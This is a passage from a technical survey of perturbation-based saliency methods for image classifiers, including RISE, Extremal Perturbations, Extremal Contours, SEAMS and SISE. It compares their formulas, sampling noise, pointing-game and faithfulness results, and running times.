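LIME and RISE also differ in the shape of the pieces they hide, and Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's worse maps to its superpixels. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024), whose title states its main finding, supports them on the importance of the pieces. The study tried four ways of choosing which segments to hide, with sample sizes from 50 or fewer up to 8,000. If the finding extends to RISE, its smooth, shifting squares may account for more of its success than the averaging does.

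In the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with methods that use the network's internals, but not with Grad-CAM or LIME. On VGG16, RISE hit the object 87.33% of the time on PASCAL VOC07 and 50.71% on MS COCO. The best competitor, a version of Zhang and colleagues' excitation backprop, scored 80.00% and 49.60%. On ResNet50, RISE scored 88.94% and 55.58%, slightly behind CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which scored 90.60% and 58.4%. CAM works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer.

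Petsiuk and colleagues put limited weight on these pointing game scores. If a classifier recognized cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map would highlight the road and be scored as a miss.

### Noise from random sampling

Two RISE maps of the same image differ because they use different random masks. In the two-dog image, the true gap between A and C is 0.2. With 100 masks, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so roughly one map in thirty would rank the background region C above the dog in A. Quadrupling the number of masks halves this standard deviation, so it falls to about 0.05 with 400 masks and 0.017 with 4,000.

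That is small compared with a gap of 0.2, but not compared with the gaps in images with more redundancy. If five separate regions each contained a dog, the gap between dog and background would be only 0.025, and the typical error with 4,000 masks would be 0.02.

Part of the error arises because RISE divides by the expected share of masks that show a region, while the actual share varies slightly from sample to sample. If A is visible in 54 of 100 masks instead of the expected 50, its value rises by 8% from this alone. Dividing by the actual count would make A's value always exactly 0.9 and, with 100 masks, cut the error in the gap from 0.11 to about 0.05.

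Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE sometimes gives noisy maps, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. In their failure cases, the map highlights the important features but also scattered patches of background. They cite the low variation between their three pointing-game runs as evidence that the choice of random masks matters little. But each run's score is an average over a whole dataset, which mostly cancels out the noise in individual maps, so the choice of masks can still affect someone who relies on a single map.

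*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (2020) criticizes RISE for this instability and replaces the random masks with masks drawn from the network's activations.

Using more masks can make RISE maps more consistent. Sakowicz made independent sets of maps on grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, with 50,000 masks per map, six to twelve times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used. Within each set, the maps had an average structural similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical. However, in later tests with different fill-in values, RISE maps often failed to converge.

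### Getting finer detail

A 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to produce a sharp outline, but a finer grid makes the map noisier. Sakowicz found that about 300 masks are usually enough for a stable map on a coarse grid. On grids finer than 12 by 12, the maps were noisy unless he used more than 10,000 masks. Smaller cells also make it less likely that a single mask leaves a whole feature visible.

His alternative, VRISE, keeps the number of cells low but changes their shape. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, dividing the image into irregular polygons called Voronoi cells. Each mask shows some polygons, hides the others and blurs the boundaries. VRISE uses many different sets of polygons for one map, so edges fall in different places and the average can follow an outline more closely than large squares can. Making the masks takes longer because the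 program must draw and blur the polygons at full size.

Sakowicz also removes masks that show everything or hide everything. A fully visible mask raises all pixels equally and a fully hidden one adds nothing, so neither helps to locate the evidence. With s by s cells and a keep probability p, the chance of drawing one of these masks is

p^(s²) + (1 − p)^(s²)

On a 3 by 3 grid with p = 0.1, the chance of drawing a useless mask is about 39%. Removing these masks made the maps settle faster at first, but the advantage faded as the number of masks grew. With the original RISE settings (49 cells and p = 0.5), the chance is below one in a hundred trillion, so removing them makes no practical difference.

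Together, the two changes improved insertion and deletion scores on the ImageNet validation photographs, an improvement Sakowicz calls modest but universal. The gains were larger for images with several objects of the same class, where RISE also has the smallest gaps to detect. Pointing game results improved only when the hidden pieces were large. Voronoi cells therefore recover some of the detail that a coarse grid loses, but a finer grid still needs more masks.

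### How much a set of masks can reveal

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) calculate a lower limit on the number of runs that any masking method needs. Their analysis is for LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear function to the scores of random masks. RISE also collects scores for random masks, so the argument is relevant to it too.

The analysis treats the explanation as a message and each run of the classifier as one use of a noisy communication channel. It assumes that the image has d regions, each with a fixed weight, and that only k of the weights are nonzero. The score of a masked image is the sum of the visible regions' weights plus Gaussian noise that is independent across runs. The task is to identify exactly which k regions have nonzero weights.

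The number of possible answers determines how much information the task requires. If 5 cells of a 7 by 7 grid matter, there are about 1.9 million ways to choose them, and picking out the right one takes about 21 bits, the equivalent of 21 yes-or-no answers. The amount that one run can provide depends on the noise:

bits per run = ½ × log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

Here the signal variance measures how much the sum of the visible weights could vary, given what is unknown about them. If this variance is three times the noise variance, a run provides at most ½ × log₂ 4 = 1 bit, so no method can reliably identify the five cells in fewer than about 21 runs.

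Karakaya and Ercetin prove that this limit is sharp for long series of runs. If the task requires more bits per run than a run can provide, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 for any method. If it requires fewer, a method that checks every possible set of k regions finds the right one with probability approaching 1.

Practical methods need more runs than this exhaustive search. In a simulation with 12 regions, two of which mattered, the search began to succeed close to the theoretical limit. LIME's sparse regression, which pushes most weights to zero, needed more runs, and ordinary regression, as in KernelSHAP, needed the most.

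The limit also explains why finer maps take more computation. An area that covers 5 of the 49 cells on the coarse grid covers about 80 of the 784 cells on a 28 by 28 grid, and identifying those cells takes about 370 bits instead of 21. Karakaya and Ercetin's calculation keeps k, the number of cells to identify, fixed as the grid gets finer, so the computation grows more slowly. This assumption suits a cue that stays within a few cells, but an object such as a dog covers more cells on a finer grid.

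A test of the effect of resolution used a photograph of an astronaut, 300 runs, and an artificial model that added up the brightness of the face with some noise. The recovered map matched the true one well when the image had far fewer than 150 regions, then got rapidly worse and became almost useless as the number approached 300. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because a linear regression becomes unreliable anyway when it has as many unknown weights as measurements.

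The assumption of Gaussian noise is harder to defend for an ordinary classifier, which always returns the same score for the same masked image. Most of the "noise" is then the linear function's error, like the 0.2 in the two-dog image. That error follows a fixed pattern, which a method that models joint effects can learn. In the two-dog image, 16 runs reveal everything. Karakaya and Ercetin acknowledge that treating such errors as Gaussian noise gives a lower bound on what a run can reveal, so a run of a real classifier may reveal more, and a task that the theory rules out may still be possible.

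Their simulations support the pessimistic reading for linear methods. When joint effects were about as strong as the individual weights, both kinds of regression kept making errors even without random noise.

RISE has an easier task in one respect, because a map can be useful without identifying every relevant cell exactly. But it probably uses its runs less efficiently than a regression, because it only averages. A regression estimates the effects of all the regions together, so its estimate for C can account for the dog in B. In the RISE average for C, the effect of B on the score adds noise.

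## Extremal Perturbations: the best region of a given size

Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi introduced Extremal Perturbations in 2019 in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Unlike RISE, the method searches for a best mask, whose area the user sets in advance. If the user chooses 10% of the image, for example, the method uses gradient descent to search for the region of that size that gives the highest target score when everything else is blurred.

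Let f be the target score and m ⊗ x the image x under the mask m. For an area a, given as a fraction of the image, the method looks for

m_a = the smooth mask of area a with the highest f(m ⊗ x)

A user who does not know which area to ask for can compute masks for several areas and take the smallest one that reaches a chosen threshold f₀:

a* = the smallest a for which f(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ f₀

The mask for the area a* is the extremal mask. No smaller smooth mask reaches the threshold, because otherwise a* would be smaller. This conclusion depends on finding the best mask at each area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. Fong and colleagues also try only areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, so when they report an extremal area of 20%, the true value could be anything above 10% and up to 20%.

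Extremal Perturbations doesn't need the penalty weights that Meaningful Perturbations uses. All the candidate masks have the same area, so a size penalty would be the same for each of them. The search includes only smooth masks, so it doesn't need a roughness penalty either, and masks can be compared by score alone. The user still chooses the threshold, the smoothness of the masks and the strength of the blur, but a threshold such as "the score of the whole image" is easier to interpret than a size weight of 0.0001.

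### Holding the area fixed

Gradient descent changes mask values gradually, so the mask must allow any value between 0 and 1. The method then needs a way to push these values towards a region of the right size. Fixing their sum would not work, because a mask of 0.2 everywhere has the same sum as a mask that shows one fifth of the image and hides the rest. Counting the values close to 1 would work better, but would require choosing a threshold.

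Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the list that a perfect mask would produce, in which a share 1 − a of the values are zeros and the rest are ones. The penalty is

R_a(m) = Σ (sorted mask value − target value)²

Suppose a mask has five cells with the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the target area is 40%. The sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.31. Reducing the penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the other three towards 0. A mask of 0.4 everywhere has the right total, but its penalty is 1.2.

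Gradients can still be used with sorting. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi explain in the paper's *Supplementary Materials* that the program records where each sorted value came from and sends its gradient back to that position. The order itself has no gradient, but it can change from one step to the next.

The search then maximises

f(m ⊗ x) − λ × R_a(m)

The user has already set the size of the region, and the penalty weight λ only enforces it. Fong and colleagues therefore make λ as large as the numerical calculation allows. Beyond a certain point, its exact value should have little effect on the mask.

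### Smooth masks with solid centres

Without a limit on fine detail, the search could produce the adversarial patterns that were a problem for Meaningful Perturbations. The usual remedy is to learn a coarse mask and blur it, so that each value becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. But averaging also lowers the peaks. Suppose a row of the coarse mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the blur gives each neighbour half the weight of the centre. The blurred row is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so the cell that should be fully visible is half hidden, and the mask cannot match a target list that contains ones.

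Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum. If m̄ is the coarse mask and k is a smooth bump with height 1 at its centre, the value at pixel u is

m(u) = the largest value of k(u − v) × m̄(v) over all positions v

Each coarse cell contributes a bump scaled by its own value, and each pixel takes the largest value that any bump has there. The row in the example becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, so the centre stays fully visible. Fong and colleagues prove that a coarse value of 1 stays 1. They also prove that the finished mask never changes more steeply than the bump does, whereas a roughness penalty only discourages steep changes.

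The bump is flat in the middle and then fades:

k(z) = exp(−max(0, z − 1)² / 4)

where z is the scaled distance from the centre. Its height is 1 up to z = 1, then 0.78 at z = 2 and 0.37 at z = 3. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make the bump grow outwards, contrary to its own description.

Taking a maximum causes a problem for gradient descent. Only the highest bump affects a pixel, so the cells behind lower bumps get no gradient from it. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smoothed maximum, which is a weighted average that favours large values:

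smax(f) = Σ f × exp(f / T) / Σ exp(f / T)

Here f stands for the bump heights at one pixel. The result is close to the maximum when T is near 0, and close to the ordinary average when T is very large. At the paper's setting of about 0.05, two bumps of height 0.6 and 0.5 get weights in the ratio 7.4 to 1. The result is about 0.59, and both cells get a gradient.

### The blur and the search

With a blurred fill-in and a mask value between 0 and 1, the masking formula used so far leaves a faint but sharp copy of the object on top of the blurred one. Extremal Perturbations uses the mask to set the strength of the blur instead:

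masked pixel at u = the image at u, blurred with width σ_max × (1 − m(u))

A mask value of 1 gives no blur and a value of 0 gives the full blur. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, where a pixel at distance d has weight exp(−d² / 2σ²) and σ is the width of the blur. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the brightness from changing with the width. Computing a separate blur for every pixel would be slow, so the program prepares a stack of increasingly blurred copies and interpolates between them.

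The search for one area goes as follows.

1. Start with a coarse mask of ones, so that the whole image is visible.
2. Turn the coarse mask into a smooth one and blur the image accordingly.
3. Run the classifier and subtract λ × R_a(m) from the target score.
4. Use backpropagation to find how each coarse value affects this total, and change the values to increase it.
5. Repeat for 1,600 steps, doubling λ one third and two thirds of the way through, from 300 to 1,200.

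The mask's starting value is uncertain, because a figure in the supplementary materials describes masks that start at one half. Either way, the sorting penalty pushes up the values that are already highest. A lower λ at the beginning presumably gives the target score more influence over which cells have those values.

### How the score grows with area

For most tests, Fong and colleagues used VGG16 on ImageNet photographs, with the raw class score as the target score and the whole image's score as the threshold. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best region covering about 15% of the area scored higher than the whole photograph. Blurring only the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the entire image. For this photograph, then, preservation and deletion pick out much the same region.

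Part of an image can score higher than the whole image, possibly because the mask removes background that contains evidence against the class. But the search also picks whichever mask raises the score most, and some of that increase may come from a chance effect of the blur.

Small masks tend to show the most distinctive part of an object. At 5%, they keep a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk, and at 20% they cover more of each object. About four in five examples in the supplementary materials have an extremal area of 20% or less. The largest areas are 60% for a brain coral and 80% for one of the vultures.

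Fong and colleagues also tested whether a larger area always gives at least as high a score, up to the extremal area. It did for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. This figure is less impressive if they used the same six areas as elsewhere, because an image with an extremal area of 10% would then have only one smaller area, 5%, and would pass automatically with nothing to compare. About a third of the examples in the supplementary materials have extremal areas of 10% or less.

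The test also compares the best region of one size with the best region of another, which is different from adding pixels to a given region. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small set of pixels is enough for a classifier to predict "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the prediction to a young newt. A search for the best larger region can leave out those 20 pixels.

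### The pointing game and randomised weights

The finished masks are nearly binary, so they have no single highest point to use in the pointing game. Fong and colleagues therefore computed masks of four small sizes, added them together and smoothed the sum. The peak of the smoothed sum tends to lie where the masks overlap. Fong and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
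|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Extremal Perturbations beats RISE in all four columns and the plain gradient by a wide margin, but Grad-CAM beats it in three of the four. Its lead over RISE depends on whose RISE results are used. Petsiuk and colleagues reported 88.94% for ResNet50 on VOC07, which would make the two methods equal there.

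The scores come from *TorchRay*, a library for the neural network framework PyTorch that Fong and colleagues released with the paper. It contains their method, several backpropagation methods and code for reproducing published results. In the documentation, Facebook Research lists Extremal Perturbations as a perturbation method but notes that such methods fall between black-box and white-box. The search needs the classifier's gradients but requires no assumptions about its layers. The library is no longer maintained, and its owner archived it in September 2021, according to Facebook Research's *Issues* page.

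Another check is whether the masks depend on what the classifier has learned. Replacing its trained weights with random ones should change a map of what it uses. If a method's maps stayed the same, it would be responding to the image alone, as an edge detector does. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018, and Fong and colleagues applied it to VGG16. They randomised the layers one after another, from last to first, and computed new masks each time, using a version of their method that rewards a high score inside the mask and a low score outside it.

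The masks still fell on the object when only the last three layers were random. They began to look random when the replacement reached the fourth or fifth block of convolutional layers. According to Fong and colleagues, the randomised output is a random mixture of features from the last convolutional layer, and those features still respond to the object. This explanation is plausible, since the search maximises the actual output of the altered network. But the evidence is limited to masks for three photographs (a junco, some corn and an Irish terrier), with no measurement of how similar the masks were.

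### Choosing channels inside the network

The same search can select features inside the network instead of pixels. A layer of an image classifier produces many channels, each a grid of activations that shows how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. Fong and colleagues used a layer of the network GoogLeNet with 528 channels of 14 by 14 values. Their mask has one number per channel, which multiplies the whole grid, and the search looks for the best set of a given number of channels:

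m_a = the channel mask with the highest f_rest(m ⊗ activations) − λ × R_a(m)

Here f_rest is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The sorting penalty is the same as before. There is no smoothing, because channels with neighbouring indices have no particular relation to each other. Fong and colleagues tried 21 channel counts and chose the smallest that restored the original class score.

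A list of channel numbers means nothing to a person, so they turn the selected channels into a picture by feature inversion. This is another search, for an image I whose activations match the selected ones as strongly as possible:

I* = the image with the highest (m ⊗ activations of x) · (activations of I)

The dot means multiplying the two sets of activations value by value and adding up the results. The differences between a picture made from all the channels and one made from only the selected channels suggest what the selected channels encode. Averaging the masks over all images of a class shows which channel matters most for that class. The pictures for two such channels looked highly specific to their classes.

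The number of channels needed in the supplementary examples ranges from 1, for a honeycomb and a banana, to 100, for a fireboat. Even when one channel is enough, the network may normally rely on others too. Setting the other 527 channels to zero gives the later layers activations unlike any in training, so a high score may be less informative than usual.

### One dog or both

In the two-dog image, fixing the area removes the switch at λ = 1.6, but the preservation version has a new problem. The table gives the dog score with only the chosen regions visible, with only the rest visible, and the difference between the two scores.

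| Regions chosen | Area | Score of chosen regions | Score of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 25% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B (dog) | 25% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| A and B | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C and D | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

At an area of 25%, keeping A and keeping B are equally good, so the method reports one dog and leaves out the other. Which one it reports depends on where the search starts. If A's value starts slightly higher than B's, the sorting penalty pushes A's value up and B's down, and the score never falls enough to reverse this. With a threshold of 0.9, the extremal area is 25%, and the method never reports the second dog.

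Setting the area to 50% doesn't reliably add the second dog. Five of the six possible pairs contain a dog and score 0.9, so once the search has selected A, it can fill the rest of the area with B, C or D. A reader who saw A and C highlighted might conclude that the background in C matters.

The deletion version does better because its only solution at 50% is to hide A and B. The version that Fong and colleagues used for the randomised weights maximises the difference in the last column. At 50% it also has a single best solution, A and B, but at 25% it has the same tie as the preservation version. With a fixed area, the user has to choose how large that area should be instead of how heavily to penalise each region.

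In real images, a raw class score can keep rising after the probability has almost reached 1. If two dogs give a higher raw score than one, the preservation version favors a mask that includes both. This may be why Fong and colleagues found masks that picked out several separate objects, such as a group of impala, while the masks from Meaningful Perturbations always formed one connected patch. That comparison used a different network for each method, so the networks may explain some of the difference.

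### Counting sufficient regions

In the Oregon State review, about 30% of the photographs had more than one sufficient region. Shitole, Li and colleagues had earlier searched all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for minimal sufficient explanations in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), using the same 7 by 7 grid and 90% level. A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of squares that reaches this level but falls below it if any square is removed.

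They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising sets of squares and extends them one square at a time. In the largest version, the search starts with the 15 squares that an existing saliency map ranks highest. It makes 15 new sets from each one by adding a different square, again in the map's order, and runs the classifier on every new set. It keeps the 15 sets with the highest confidence and repeats the process until they reach the 90% level.

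For about 80% of the images, ten squares or fewer (at most 20% of the area) were enough for VGG. This is close to the areas in the Extremal Perturbations examples, although the thresholds differ. When Grad-CAM or I-GOS chose the ten squares, only about half of the images reached the 90% level.

The largest search found two to four separate sufficient regions in 18% of the images and only one in 79%. When two regions could share one square, 31% had two to five. This agrees with the review's figure. Shitole and colleagues also report averages of about two regions per image without overlap and about five with one shared square, but these conflict with the percentages. With 79% of images at one region and 15% at two, the average without overlap would be about 1.2 unless the few remaining images had more than twenty regions each.

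The true number of regions could be higher, because the search covers only squares that the saliency map ranks near the top. The search found slightly fewer regions for ResNet50 than for VGG. Shitole and colleagues suspect that the maps guiding the search caused this gap, which may not reflect a difference between the networks.

When an image has several sufficient regions, a single saliency map cannot show how they relate. In the two-dog example, either region A or region B is enough, but a map with both equally bright could also mean that both are needed. Shitole and colleagues therefore draw a structured attention graph, which starts with up to three sufficient regions that overlap little. Each region branches into copies with one square removed, labelled with the remaining confidence, and more squares are removed until the confidence falls below 40%. People predicted the effect of covering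 parts of an image better with these graphs than with ordinary saliency maps.

One graph shows why VGG mistook a photograph of a seashore for a shopping cart. A fence on the shore looked like the wire basket of a cart. The fence alone gave the classifier 52% confidence, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough. A saliency map could have highlighted both without showing that the reflection only added to the evidence from the fence.

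The graph can be read as a list of alternatives only if adding squares to a sufficient region never makes it insufficient. The ladybug example shows that this isn't always true. The graph still correctly records the combinations that the classifier was run on, but larger sets won't necessarily also work.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses the same 90% rule and beam search for ResNet50, but replaces the squares with superpixels, which can follow the outlines of objects.

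Another approach is to run a mask search repeatedly and prevent each new mask from overlapping the earlier ones. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) does this with masks produced by a small neural network. For a photograph of a boat, the first masks showed parts of the boat, and later ones showed the water and the sky. Across ImageNet photographs, the later masks fell more often on the edge of the annotated object or outside it.

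Byra and Skibbe take the boat example as evidence that the classifier associates boats with their surroundings. They may be right, but a search for a mask of fixed size always returns a region, even if that region doesn't support the prediction. In the two-dog image, the first two masks would show A and B, and the third would have to show background. To tell a real alternative from a leftover region, a user has to check whether each mask reaches the threshold by itself.

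### Extremal Contours: learning an outline

A free mask can break up into several pieces or contain artefacts, even when it is smooth. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, learn a closed outline instead. It has a centre and a radius that varies with the angle θ:

radius(θ) = r₀ + the real part of Σ w_k × exp(i k θ), for k from 1 to K

When all the weights w_k are zero, the outline is a circle of radius r₀. The first terms make broad changes to this circle, and later terms add finer ripples. With the usual K = 5, there are 13 numbers to learn: two for the centre, one for r₀ and two for each weight. A straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside it, so the region is always in one piece and has no holes. The shape is too constrained to form the fine patterns that can fool a network.

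The objective compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise an image before classifying it. An outline scores well if showing only the area inside it gives nearly the same embedding as the original image, and showing only the area outside it gives a very different one. Because the method uses embeddings, it also works on networks trained without class labels, such as DINO.

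Two penalties return, one for area and one for ripples. The area weight adjusts itself during the search:

area weight = min(5, 1 / (1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the embeddings of the visible region and the original. The weight is 2 at a similarity of 0.5 and 5 from 0.8 upwards, so the region is pushed harder to shrink once it preserves the embedding well. Karimzadeh and colleagues describe the balance between area and fidelity as the user's preference. They also offer a version with a fixed target area. Drawing its outlines for several areas produces something like a contour map of the evidence.

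They tested the method on 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, and compared it with Extremal Perturbations (which they call "Smooth Mask") and several gradient methods. One measure, relevance mass, is the share of a map's positive values that lies inside the annotated object.

| Images and network | Extremal Perturbations | Extremal Contours |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
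| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The outlines fit the annotated objects better in three of the four comparisons, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four. A compact, rounded region also tends to fit an object well, whichever parts of the image the network used. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. On ImageNet with ResNet50, Extremal Perturbations scored 0.091 and Extremal Contours 0.050, where higher is better. For DINO, the main results list −0.052 for Extremal Perturbations and 0.045 for Extremal Contours, but the appendix lists 0.010 and −0.033, with confidence intervals that include zero, so the claim that outlines are more faithful for DINO has no clear support.

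From nine starting points spread over a photograph, the search always placed the outline around the same object. Karimzadeh and colleagues add that starting far from the object makes the search slower and more likely to get stuck. For images with several objects, they run two or four outlines at once and combine them. Two outlines could cover both dogs, A and B, and the objective favours this because the area outside the mask still produces the dog embedding until both dogs are covered. But the user has to choose the number of outlines, and in one of the paper's examples, four outlines failed to cover the objects. The method also favours round shapes, so it has trouble with long, thin objects.

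### SEAMS: matching the original output

Extremal Perturbations looks for the highest score it can get, which may be above the score of the original image. SEAMS, the preservation method from Trędowicz and colleagues, looks for a small set of pixels that reproduces the original output. Its total is

total = average squared difference from the original output + 2 × α

where α is a budget for how much of the image can stay visible. The search learns α along with the mask. At each step, the program makes the mask values positive, rescales them so that their average equals α and cuts off anything above 1. Raising one pixel therefore lowers the others, and the finished mask is close to on-or-off without any sorting.

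SEAMS replaces the hidden pixels with a mix of two copies of the image, one heavily blurred and the other rotated, warped and recoloured. The second copy makes it harder to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. SEAMS also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the combined image before each run, so a mask has to work under a range of conditions.

If we treat α as the fraction of the two-dog image that stays visible, keeping A alone reproduces the score of 0.9 and gives a total of 0 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Keeping both dogs gives 1.0, and hiding everything gives 0.8² = 0.64. Keeping one dog therefore gives the lowest total, but again nothing in the objective favors A over B. If the weight on α were above 2.56 instead of 2, hiding everything would give the lowest total. SEAMS therefore depends on a penalty weight and looks for only one sufficient region.

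The target can be any output of the network. For a photograph of an ice-cream sundae, a vision transformer assigned a probability of 0.47 to "ice cream" and 0.44 to "chocolate sauce". The "ice cream" mask selected the white scoop and the "chocolate sauce" mask selected the brown sauce, with each mask limited to less than 2% of the image.

The comparison of SEAMS with iGOS++ also included Extremal Perturbations. The first two rows below give the average class probability, in per cent, when only the highest-ranked pixels are kept and the rest are filled in. The last row gives the area under the curve as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-ranked.

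| Test on the transformer ViT-B/16 | Extremal Perturbations | iGOS++ | SEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% kept (higher is better) | 23.7 | 42.8 | 74.2 |
| Top 20% kept (higher is better) | 47.7 | 67.5 | 80.2 |
| Top pixels removed first (lower is better) | 44.4 | 27.4 | 39.7 |

SEAMS is far ahead when few pixels remain, but iGOS++ does better when the top pixels disappear. Extremal Perturbations comes last in every row.

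Tests that keep few pixels penalize compact masks, as two controls on a smaller transformer show. Keeping a random scatter of 10% of the pixels gave an average class probability of 51.6%, while keeping a box of the same size in the centre gave 13.5%. The scattered pixels let the program reconstruct most of the picture by interpolation. SEAMS reached 58.8% on this network, only about seven points above the random scatter. Extremal Perturbations produces smooth, solid regions that resemble the box more than the scatter, so part of its low score probably comes from how the test fills in missing pixels.

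Other measurements tested whether the masks are stable and whether they depend on the network. On a small vision transformer, masks for the same image from different random seeds overlapped by 0.62 on average, where 1 means identical regions. Masks from that transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by only 0.13. The two networks therefore seem to need different pixels for the same answer, and randomness in the search explains only a small part of the difference. When Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all the weights of a network, the new masks overlapped with the originals by 0.04 on average over 100 images. This measures the kind of change that Fong and colleagues showed in pictures, although randomising all the weights at once is an easier check to pass than randomising them layer by layer.

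Whether the pixels that SEAMS selects are enough for the classifier to recognise the object depends on what surrounds them. For ten test images, the average class probability was 0.934 when the rest of the image was blurred and 0.682 when it was replaced with plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a bird related to the cuckoo, the probability was 1.000 with blur and 0.261 with grey.

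## Transformer Input Sampling and other ways to choose the masks

RISE and Extremal Perturbations are slow because RISE runs the classifier thousands of times per image and Extremal Perturbations takes 1,600 optimization steps for each area. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, which introduced a faster method, SISE, timed several methods on the same Tesla T4 graphics processor. The table gives the average time per map, in seconds, over 100 trials with photographs from PASCAL VOC07.

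| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbations | 87.42 | 78.37 |
| RISE | 64.28 | 26.08 |
| Score-CAM | 5.90 | 18.17 |
| SISE | 5.90 | 9.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.019 |

At these speeds, explaining ResNet50's predictions for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 15 days with RISE and 45 days with Extremal Perturbations. Grad-CAM would take 16 minutes. Score-CAM and SISE are perturbation methods too, but they run the network fewer times than RISE because they build their masks from the network's activations instead of generating them at random.

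### SISE: masks from the network's own features

SISE (Semantic Input Sampling for Explanation) makes its masks from feature maps, the grids of activations inside a convolutional network. A feature map that responds to fur has high values where the image contains fur, so it can be used as a mask that shows the fur and hides the rest. Score-CAM also uses feature maps as masks, but it takes them only from the last convolutional layer, while SISE takes them from several layers.

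1. Run the classifier on the image and collect the feature maps from the last layer of each convolutional block.
2. Compute the average gradient of the target score with respect to each feature map, and discard the feature maps for which it is zero or negative.
3. Enlarge the remaining feature maps to the size of the image and rescale their values to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the image by each of these masks, run the classifier and record the target score.
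5. For each layer, add up the masks with their scores as weights. This gives one saliency map per layer.
6. Merge these maps, starting with the earliest layers.

The gradient only determines which masks to try, and the weights come from running the classifier. For ResNet50, the second step reduces 3,904 feature maps to about 1,900, whereas RISE uses 8,000 random masks.

SISE also divides each mask by the sum of its values, so a mask that shows most of the image adds little to any one pixel's value. If we apply this rule to the two-dog image, using the 15 masks that show at least one region, the background region C gets 64% of the value of the dog in A, compared with 78% under RISE.

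The merging step combines fine detail from early layers, which respond to edges anywhere in the image, with the object's rough location from late layers. SISE adds the maps of two consecutive layers, then removes everything outside the area that is active in the later map. It repeats this with each later layer, so fine detail remains only where the later maps are also active.

One test on VOC07 kept only the 15% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how much of its confidence ResNet50 lost. The average loss was 30.9% with SISE, 35.8% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with Extremal Perturbations and 39.8% with RISE. On VGG16, SISE's lead over RISE was only about one percentage point.

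Another test measured the share of a map's total value that lies inside the annotated object. On ResNet50, SISE scored 66.1%, Extremal Perturbations 63.2% and RISE only 32.9%. RISE's low score is probably due largely to the high values it gives to background. When only the top 20% of pixels counted, RISE's maps overlapped the annotated objects slightly better than those of Extremal Perturbations (27.4% against 26.3%).

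SISE can run even faster if it keeps only the feature maps whose average gradient is above a chosen fraction of the largest average gradient. At a fraction of 0.5, a saliency map took 0.65 seconds, 40 times as fast as RISE. The loss of confidence rose from 30.9% to 33.3%, which was still better than RISE's. At 0.75, the loss was 38.8%, and SISE lost most of its advantage over RISE on this measure.

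SISE uses no random sampling, so it avoids the noise in individual RISE maps. However, it needs access to the network's layers and gradients, and it works only on convolutional networks. *P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) notes that SISE and its successor Ada-SISE blur the distinction between gradient and perturbation methods, because both use gradients and intermediate feature maps to perturb the image.

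### Hierarchical Perturbation: large squares first

A black-box method can also run the model fewer times by ignoring parts of the image that don't seem to matter. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) does this with a version of occlusion called Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe, which starts with large squares and subdivides only the important ones.

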